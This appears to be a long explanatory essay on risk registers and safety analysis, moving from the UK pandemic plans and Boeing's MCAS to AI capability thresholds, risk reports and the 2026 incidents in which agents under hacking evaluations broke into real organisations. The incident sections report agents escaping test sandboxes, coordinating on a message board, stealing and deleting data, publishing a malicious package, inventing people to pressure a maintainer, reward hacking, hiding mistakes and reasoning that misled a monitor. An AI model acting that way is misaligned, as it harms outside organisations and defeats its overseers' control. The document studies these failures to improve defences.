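
The researchers call the evidence on colour preliminary, and neither pair of studies involved risk managers spending a real budget. Still, both pairs come closer than most research to a decisive experiment, because they changed only the picture and measured a choice between defences.

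### A prompt for discussion

Many practitioners would reply that Cox criticises the matrix as a way to calculate risk, while they use it to prompt discussion. Sutherland and colleagues mention that risk managers often use a matrix to help them think through what might happen and what they could do about it. On this view, the exact cell hardly matters, because the value comes from getting an engineer, an accountant and a lawyer to discuss the same danger.

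Scoring can reveal that people mean different things by the same risk. If one person at the shop scores the forbidden refunds as a 2 for severity and another scores them as a 5, they will soon discover that one is thinking of small mistakes and the other of a theft. They might then split the row in two, which is more useful than any score. The study of risk maps in the Norwegian oil industry likewise found that the maps helped separate companies work together.

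But this defence of risk matrices applies only to the people who were in the meeting. Everyone else sees the cell without the reasoning behind it, and uses it to rank projects. A company that wants the benefits of discussion could record who disagreed and why, and set budgets by another method. Nobody seems to have tested whether discussing a matrix leads to better defences than discussing a plain list. A group can also settle on the wrong event and keep planning for it for years, as the British government did with its pandemic plans.

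### The pandemic that Britain planned for

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. The report examined how the government had assessed pandemic risk before 2020 and concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government kept a secret national risk assessment and published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they considered plausible. They then scored its likelihood and impact and put it on a matrix.

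The 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. The worst case for pandemic influenza was half the population falling ill and up to 750,000 deaths. For an emerging infectious disease, it was several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. The second entry drew on outbreaks such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that health workers had contained in 2003.

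Covid-19 had features of both entries. It was caused by a new coronavirus, like SARS, but spread through the whole population, like influenza. More than 230,000 people in the UK had died with it by the end of 2023. The scores weren't necessarily wrong, since an influenza pandemic was a serious danger and most outbreaks of new diseases do stay small. But planners prepared only for the single scenario that represented each entry.

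The two entries also called for different defences. The government prepared for influenza by stockpiling antiviral drugs and planning for vaccines and large numbers of deaths. Its 2011 strategy stated that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and that trying would waste resources. For a small outbreak of a new disease, the government had specialist hospital beds and teams who could trace the contacts of a few patients. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build a system that could test, trace and isolate people on a very large scale, and the Inquiry found that they had paid damagingly little attention to one.

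A worst-case scenario can hide this kind of omission. If planners start by assuming hundreds of thousands of deaths, they will ask how many hospital beds and mortuary places they need, and are less likely to ask how to prevent the deaths. The Inquiry criticised the government for concentrating on the effects of a disease rather than on preventing its spread, and for giving too little thought to how one emergency can set off others.

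The Inquiry had documents and sworn testimony, so its findings are good evidence that people planned from the register. They are weaker evidence that a better register would have been enough, because the Inquiry also blamed confusingly organised institutions, advisers who thought too much alike, and ministers who did not challenge them. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had also taken staff away from work on pandemics. Some warnings from outside the influenza scenario did reach officials, including questions about quarantine and contact tracing raised in a 2016 exercise on MERS, another coronavirus disease.

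Experience may matter more than a register's format. South Korea built up its testing and tracing after an outbreak of MERS in 2015, whereas Britain's most recent pandemic had been the fairly mild 2009 influenza.

The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk, including how people could prevent them. A register would then have several rows for a pandemic, such as one for a disease that spreads before people feel ill and another for a disease that mostly harms children. More rows mean more work, and somebody still has to choose them, but they make it easy to spot a defence that helps in, say, five rows out of six, as large-scale testing would have.

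### The severity class behind a single sensor

Aircraft designers use severity scores more strictly than most organisations, because the score decides which defences the law requires. In the United States, a failure with "major" effects must happen less often than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and about once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. In addition, no single broken part may cause a catastrophic failure.

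Boeing designed the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software used readings from a small vane on the side of the aircraft, which measured the angle at which the wings met the air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

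On 29 October 2018, a faulty vane reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed for the same reason on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had considered an unintended activation of MCAS and, according to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), had classed it as "major" in normal flight. It chose that classification because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem quickly, pull the nose back up and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moves the tail.

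Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have, but it did not simulate the broken vane, which would also have set off several other warnings. On the real flights, the pilots felt their controls shake and received speed and altitude alerts while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would cope with all of this at once.

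A 2012 simulator test had provided contrary evidence. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic", according to the final report on the aircraft by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Official guidance assumed a response within about four seconds.

Indonesia's accident investigators directly linked the score to the missing defence. Their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash found that Boeing had judged a single sensor acceptable because the company had made mistaken assumptions about pilots and had not fully reviewed the warnings they would face. The design met the certification requirements for its hazard class.

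Other registers can share this circular reasoning. Boeing counted on one defence, the pilot, when it chose the severity class. That class did not require a second sensor, so the pilot was the only defence left, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The online shop would make the same mistake if it rated a wrong refund as minor because a supervisor reviews refunds every evening, then used that rating to justify reviewing only a few.

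Commercial pressure also had an influence, and it may have come before the score. The House committee describes heavy pressure to keep costs down and avoid delays. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a small change. A Boeing engineer saw the danger despite the rating, and asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. The low rating made that question easy to answer, because the rules allowed a system with that rating to depend on one vane.

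Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software so that it compares both vanes and acts only once each time they show the nose is too high.

### Thresholds and risk reports as AI registers

AI developers have few accident statistics for the dangers that worry them most, so they can't easily fill in a likelihood column. Several instead use capability thresholds, which describe something a model might become able to do and the defences that would then be needed. The four risks in the European Union's code of practice give developers a similar set of headings.

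Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a table that works much like a register. These are its four thresholds and the main responses that the company plans:

| A model could... | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, rewards for finding weaknesses, and security measures |
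| Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and advice to governments |
| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust, such as inside an AI company | Risk reports on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them |
| Do the work of a top research team, or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, and outside review |

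The response in the sabotage row is mostly to describe the situation in a report. Stronger defences, such as restricting what models can reach inside the company, appear in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations, although it already monitors its models internally.

Earlier versions of the policy tied a row more firmly to its response. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required defences in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for everyone. Anthropic's reason is that a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to competitors with weaker protections.

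The thresholds affect where defences go. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its filters for biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. The company had published that threshold before it added the filters.

The ratings come in separate risk reports. Anthropic's February 2026 report covers each threat under the same headings: the threat, the models' current abilities, the defences, an overall assessment and what may change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the 186-page August edition, notes that two of the four ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low".

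The reasons differed from row to row. The rating for sabotage by misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic later attributed to greater uncertainty after models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, the company had discovered a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so the register had listed a defence that was partly missing. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements in its models.

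The first of these problems needs an investigation, the second a repair and the third a new set of tests. Someone who saw only the word "low" would not know which of these each row needed.

### Low because the model can't, or low because someone would stop it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the way it trains its models.

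Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

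Some arithmetic shows why the reason matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* how the company divides the risk from misalignment into three factors: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. Here are three imaginary developers, with possible harm on a scale from 0 to 100:

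| Developer | Chance of misalignment | Possible harm | Share not prevented | Expected harm | Expected harm if possible harm rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak model | 20% | 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 10 |
| B: strong safeguards | 20% | 50 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C: successful training | 0.4% | 50 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three would get the same score today. If each then builds a model that could do the maximum harm, the risk doubles for B and C but rises a hundredfold for A.

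Developer A needs tests that give warning before its models become dangerous, and it has to build safeguards before then. More filters on today's weak model would achieve little. Developer B should keep attacking its own monitoring to find gaps, because its low score depends on the monitoring working. Developer C would do better to spend its money on checking whether the training really worked, for example by looking inside the model for hidden goals.

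METR read Anthropic's position on misalignment in July 2026 as closest to A's. That position is reasonable while a model can't do much harm, because such a model doesn't need perfect safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, an argument for safety may rely heavily on limited abilities at first, but will later need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's tendencies. In an assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think these errors were a significant danger at that level of ability, but said the same standard would not be good enough for more capable models.

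METR had considered a similar argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it agreed that the risk was low, citing limited abilities and experience with earlier models. Between that review and the next, the models improved a great deal, but the main reason for the score stayed the same. A register that recorded only "low" in both years would give the impression that nothing had changed.

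It is also hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much fuller access to the company's data, METR agreed that the risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk. The threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, which it can't do if they learn months later that a model may have crossed it.

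Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The August report updated two thresholds, for automated research and for new weapons. Such a change can be an honest correction, just as a project manager may have good reasons to move the border between amber and red. Mowshowitz would still make it harder to change a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

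Mowshowitz also objects to how the August report bases its rating on a list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as by copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of later models. He finds the list useful, but doesn't accept that ruling out those eight rules out everything else. The same objection applies to the car fault tree, since each covers only the failures that were listed.

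Ratings from different companies are even harder to compare, because a "low" rating may rest on months of testing at one company and on a conversation at another. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

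A register could have a column for the reason behind each score and another for whatever would make that reason untrue. At the shop, the row for a large theft might read "low, because the payment tool stops at £500 a night", followed by "review if anyone raises the limit". When the sales team asks in November to raise the limit to £20,000 a night for Christmas returns, Finance would know that the change would also remove the shop's main defence against theft.

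## The 2026 AI agent intrusions and how two professions read them

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, to learn which defences the released version will need. In a typical test, they give an agent a pretend target and ask it to steal a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In 2026, agents taking such tests attacked real organisations.

### What the agents did

The largest case began in early July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)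 reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until 20 July, and told the public the next day. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

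The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many of them already had the correct flag but believed that the scoring program would check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four cases, all in tests that the same outside company, Irregular, had built. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it on:

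- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January, after it was unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
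- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

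A problem that is rare in each run can still be likely across many runs. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that runs 100,000 tests should expect about four runs with intrusions. AISI's rate was about 1 in 12, but all its runs had internet access, and errors in the instructions made some tasks look impossible.

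### Which defences were in place

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got round the block | Supposed to be off, but on by mistake | On deliberately |
| Filters that stop released models from hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Monitoring during the test | General security alarms | Mostly checks of a sample afterwards | General security alarms |
| How the problem came to light | An alarm, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in | A search of old records | An alarm, while tests were still running |

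OpenAI's released products have more safeguards than the models had in its tests. The products include filters against dangerous hacking and instructions for the model to stay within bounds. Customers who use the coding agent can also have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it disabled safeguards in the tests to measure the models' full capabilities.

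After the incident, OpenAI measured how much its usual protections would have helped. ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

These results are preliminary, and OpenAI ran the checks when it already knew what had gone wrong. The 100-fold figure also measures agents individually, whereas the attack grew because agents drew each other in. With so few willing agents, the message board might never have become useful, which would make the protection more effective than the figure suggests. But a single agent started the main board, and a few such agents could remain among tens of thousands.

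Anthropic ran similar checks on the three cases it studied in depth, and reports in its September assessment that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. This is a common-cause failure, because the same false belief defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor that was supposed to catch the model.

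### How far a trade-off explains the gaps

The developer switched off the filters deliberately, and with good reason. A filter that blocks hacking also blocks a hacking test, so the results would show how good the filter is instead of how dangerous the model is. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the choice defensible because nobody can understand an ability without measuring it.

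AISI is the most open about the tradeoff it made. It had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable for earlier models. That access became a normal part of testing, and AISI did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

This reasoning doesn't extend to a monitor that only watches an agent and alerts a person, because such a monitor doesn't change the score unless somebody stops the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The company now requires this monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also resumed its hacking tests with live monitoring. If developers can measure hacking ability with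 the monitors on, they didn't have to leave them off in July.

One possible explanation is a mental model in which evaluation is a kind of measurement and protection begins at release. Pipeline diagrams with a gate before release encourage this view. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) comes close to confirming this explanation. It says that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that the company needs to change how it models such threats.

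Anthropic's own security work had the same gap. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. For the tests in which its models got out, Anthropic had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

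Outsiders had made a similar assumption. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, revisited their earlier work after the incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, as opposed to widespread deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

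All of these statements date from after the intrusions, and a company may find it less embarrassing to admit to a mistaken assumption than to saving money. Monitoring thousands of long runs takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI says it is now using much more for this task. None of the companies' reports describes a discussion before the summer about whether to monitor these tests. The evidence therefore supports a deliberate trade-off as the explanation for the filters. A mistaken mental model seems more likely for the missing monitors, but cost could also explain them. Anthropic's open internet connection resulted instead from a misunderstanding between two companies.

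### The June alert

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't say why they gave this advice, and the records that could settle the question are inside the company. They may have thought that an alarm about hacking was a normal result of a hacking test, or they may have been reluctant to interrupt an expensive run late in a model's development.

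Another team had seen an agent using the message board even earlier, in late May, along with agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. But when the agents' activity brought down the internal service on 4 July, the leaders handling the incident did not understand the board's importance. Over the next two days, their staff removed exposed login details, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service. They resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

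OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident. More importantly, an alarm had already gone off in June, and nobody stopped the run.

For the most serious alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a doubtful case could continue while people investigated. The online shop with the refund agent could adopt the same rule by freezing all refunds whenever an alarm goes off and the supervisor can't explain it.

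### Failed alignment or missing precautions

Kapoor and Narayanan write that two professions drew different lessons from these events. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment. They thought training had produced models that would harm strangers to finish a task, and that the problem would grow as models learned to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. They didn't think the intrusions showed a new level of AI hacking ability.

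The two readings put defences in different places:

| | Alignment reading | Security reading |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Models pursued their task at other people's expense | Developers let capable agents reach real systems |
| Where defences belong | Mainly in training and in tests of behaviour | Mainly around the model |
| Typical defences | Remove training tasks that reward cheating; reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible | Block the internet by default; limit what each agent can reach; act on alarms |

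In July, Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, counted three competing accounts of the intrusions. One camp was simply impressed. It included the head of Hugging Face, who found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this by themselves.

#### Evidence about the models

The best evidence for the alignment reading comes from the tasks and the training. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

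(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. Training sometimes rewarded these attempts. For example, one agent copied the answer to a programming task from a place it wasn't supposed to reach and got a high score.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then putting it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated companies. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several released models. Training on flawed tasks can evidently produce this behaviour, although the experiment used a high concentration of such tasks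 and no real systems.

Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, concluded that the attack was unethical and refused to join. Others noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway. If models with the same access can act differently, better training might make refusal more common.

#### Evidence about the precautions

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) argues for the security reading. Thallam attributes the failures to faulty test environments, not to models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and argues that security standards that are years old could have prevented them. Anthropic's cases fit this reading well, since the models simply used an open connection. The UK case partly fits, because AISI could have allowed access only to the websites that the task required.

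The argument is weaker for OpenAI. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes Andrew Chipman of ProCircular, who said that OpenAI did not appear to have taken any basic measures to isolate the model. That overstates the problem, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. Chipman's recommendation to physically separate the test environment from the internet is still good. Letting the run continue in June was a failure of ordinary security practice, however capable the agents were.

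#### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic moved from one reading towards the other in six weeks. On 30 July it called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. A harness is the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real companies for simulated ones.

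That conclusion relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

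Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. The company withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed. But it also maintained that none of the intrusions would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

Both conclusions can be true, because an intrusion required both a model willing to attack and a way to reach a victim. Either a better-behaved model or a sealed environment would have prevented it. The professions' real disagreement is about which defence will fail first as models improve.

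*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misalignment in September, and that in some of them models had hidden their mistakes. Containment doesn't address this problem, because a model in a sealed test environment can still conceal an error in the work it hands over.

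Kapoor and Narayanan fall between the two professions, but closer to the security practitioners. They think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that nobody yet knows how to contain much more capable agents. They would put any additional funding into AI control, which aims to prevent an agent from doing harm even if its training has failed. They want research on new methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes in companies so that people use them. They would also make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

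### What the companies changed

All three organisations changed their precautions, and the two developers also worked on their models. An organisation following only one of the readings would have changed just one of these.

OpenAI stopped using the research model behind the attack and models derived from it. It paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for the models it planned to release next. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also built more isolated test environments, restricted their network access and extended its monitoring. In training, it now relies more on graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

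Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to keep the internet off by default and to check this before every evaluation. It also asked them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still make sense if the model discovers a connection. If the model was told "you do not have internet access", it would discover that this is false and may doubt that anything it sees is real.

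Anthropic had started repairing its training before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Its newer models behave better but still take harmful actions. In one simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

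Both Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to an agent. This is one of the easiest changes to make, and it doesn't clearly belong to either profession, because it is quality control on the test rather than a barrier around the model or a change to its values. It wouldn't prevent every incident, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. It could also lead testers to exclude a task that no model has solved, which may be the one that would reveal a new ability.

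Precautions generally came before an explanation. AISI ended its tests within an hour of the alarm, and Anthropic stopped its own on the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic had most of its new containment measures in place by the end of August, while it was still investigating why the models had behaved as they did. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers were quick to tighten containment, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models.

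### What investigators look for and what they fix

Researchers noticed long ago that accident investigators tend to find the kinds of causes they expect. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals. All eight were based on complex linear accident models, the class in which Hollnagel also put the Swiss cheese model. The manuals generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information.

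A manual of this kind affects the defences because investigators look for, and so find, the causes that its model of accidents includes. Each cause then becomes a specific problem for somebody to fix. A cause outside the model is left out of the report, so it gets no remedy. The study shows only where manuals direct investigators, and an experienced investigator may well look elsewhere.

OpenAI's response in early July followed the same two steps. Security staff looked for the weaknesses that had let the agents take over an internal service, closed the ones they found and restarted the tests. They did not look for a reason why thousands of separate agents might keep trying to get out and help each other do it, and the agents soon found other weaknesses. The security profession expects this response to a break-in, where the attacker is usually an outsider whose motives the company cannot change.

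An investigation's terms of reference can also limit what it finds. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they collaborated. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. Their report therefore describes the agents in detail, but it could not be expected to explain why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI's technical report covers lessons for security and lessons for alignment in different chapters, and the company is separately reviewing how it handled the early warnings.

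An accident doesn't necessarily change anyone's mental model. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people have explained major accidents in ways that fitted widely held ideas about safety, even when the accidents contradicted those ideas. Much of the reaction in 2026 was like this. People who already worried about alignment saw an alignment failure, and people who already thought AI companies were careless saw carelessness. Anthropic was an exception, and it changed its mind because of a new method. Its researchers found honest confusion when they mostly read the models' reasoning, but found bias once they altered the evidence and watched what the models did.

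Findings don't fully determine the remedies either. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and the same two colleagues interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. Cognitive and political biases only partly explained why recommendations departed from the causes. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a remedy was already available. There is little reason to spend another month establishing a deeper cause if nobody knows how to fix it.

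Containment came first in 2026 partly because an engineer can switch off an internet connection and confirm the same day that it is off. Nobody can remove a model's recklessness that quickly or confirm so easily that it is gone. Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training data for the origin of its biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. Using the available remedy is sensible in an emergency, and it can protect people while research continues. The risk is that the organisation then stops investigating and treats the problem it could fix as the whole problem.

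The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which developers' agents faked results, escaped from tests or did things their users did not want. METR wants deeper investigations, in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would help to find causes inside a model, but investigators would also need interviews and internal messages to learn why a tired member of staff decided that a run could continue.

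METR's agreement with Anthropic partly covers this. It gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. Investigators could therefore ask the people who planned the April security work whether anyone had suggested including evaluations and, if so, what happened to the suggestion.

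## Methods that draw the system differently

An investigator who follows a manual tends to find the causes it covers, so drawing the system differently is one way to find others. Safety engineers have several methods for this. There is fairly good evidence that these methods draw attention to different things, but much less evidence that they lead to better defences.

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Defences go on the lines that connect the causes and consequences to the event. For the online shop with the refund agent, the event could be "agent pays a refund that the rules forbid". A hostile email and a wrong entry in the order database would go on the left, and lost money and copycat fraud on the right. A team that pictures defences as slices may overlook an arrangement with the bank to recall payments,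 but a bow-tie has an obvious place for it on the right.

But somebody has to choose the event at the centre of a bow-tie diagram, and some dangers have no such event. For example, an agent that becomes slightly more generous every week to get good reviews may never reach a moment that belongs at the centre. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against bow-ties for this reason. They also object that a bow-tie traces harm to the failure of individual parts.

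An AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges the causes of an accident on six levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators, company management, operational management, the actions of people and machines, and equipment and surroundings. Arrows show how a decision on one level affected the others. After a large theft from the shop, the map might lead from a payment tool with no limit up to an engineer who gave the agent broad access to meet a deadline, and then to the directors who set the deadline, who would not appear in a pipeline diagram.

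System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson, who criticised the Swiss cheese model for assuming that barriers are independent. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so its diagram shows who or what can give orders to whom, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program, and each has a "process model", its picture of what it controls. If that picture is out of date, a sensible order can cause harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can happen even when every component works properly.

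### STPA for the refund agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) demonstrates the four stages of an STPA on an AI company. The shop's staff could work through the same stages, at least roughly, in an afternoon.

The staff start with the losses they want to avoid: the shop pays money it doesn't owe, a customer's private details reach a stranger, or an honest customer doesn't get a refund. The third had no obvious place on the OWASP list, but the staff find it here because they ask what each group of people stands to lose.

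They then describe the hazards, the conditions that could lead to each loss. One hazard is that money can leave the shop before anyone has checked the claim. They reverse this to get a constraint that no money may leave until somebody or something other than the agent has checked the claim.

The next stage is the drawing. Written as a table, a simple version looks like this:

| Controller | What it can order | What it learns in return |
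|---|---|---|
| Directors | Set the refund rules and spending limits | Monthly totals |
| Engineers | Change the agent's access or shut it down | Logs and alarms |
| Supervisor | Reverse a refund or freeze all refunds | The agent's explanation of each refund, every evening |
| Agent | Pay a refund | Confirmation that the money has gone |

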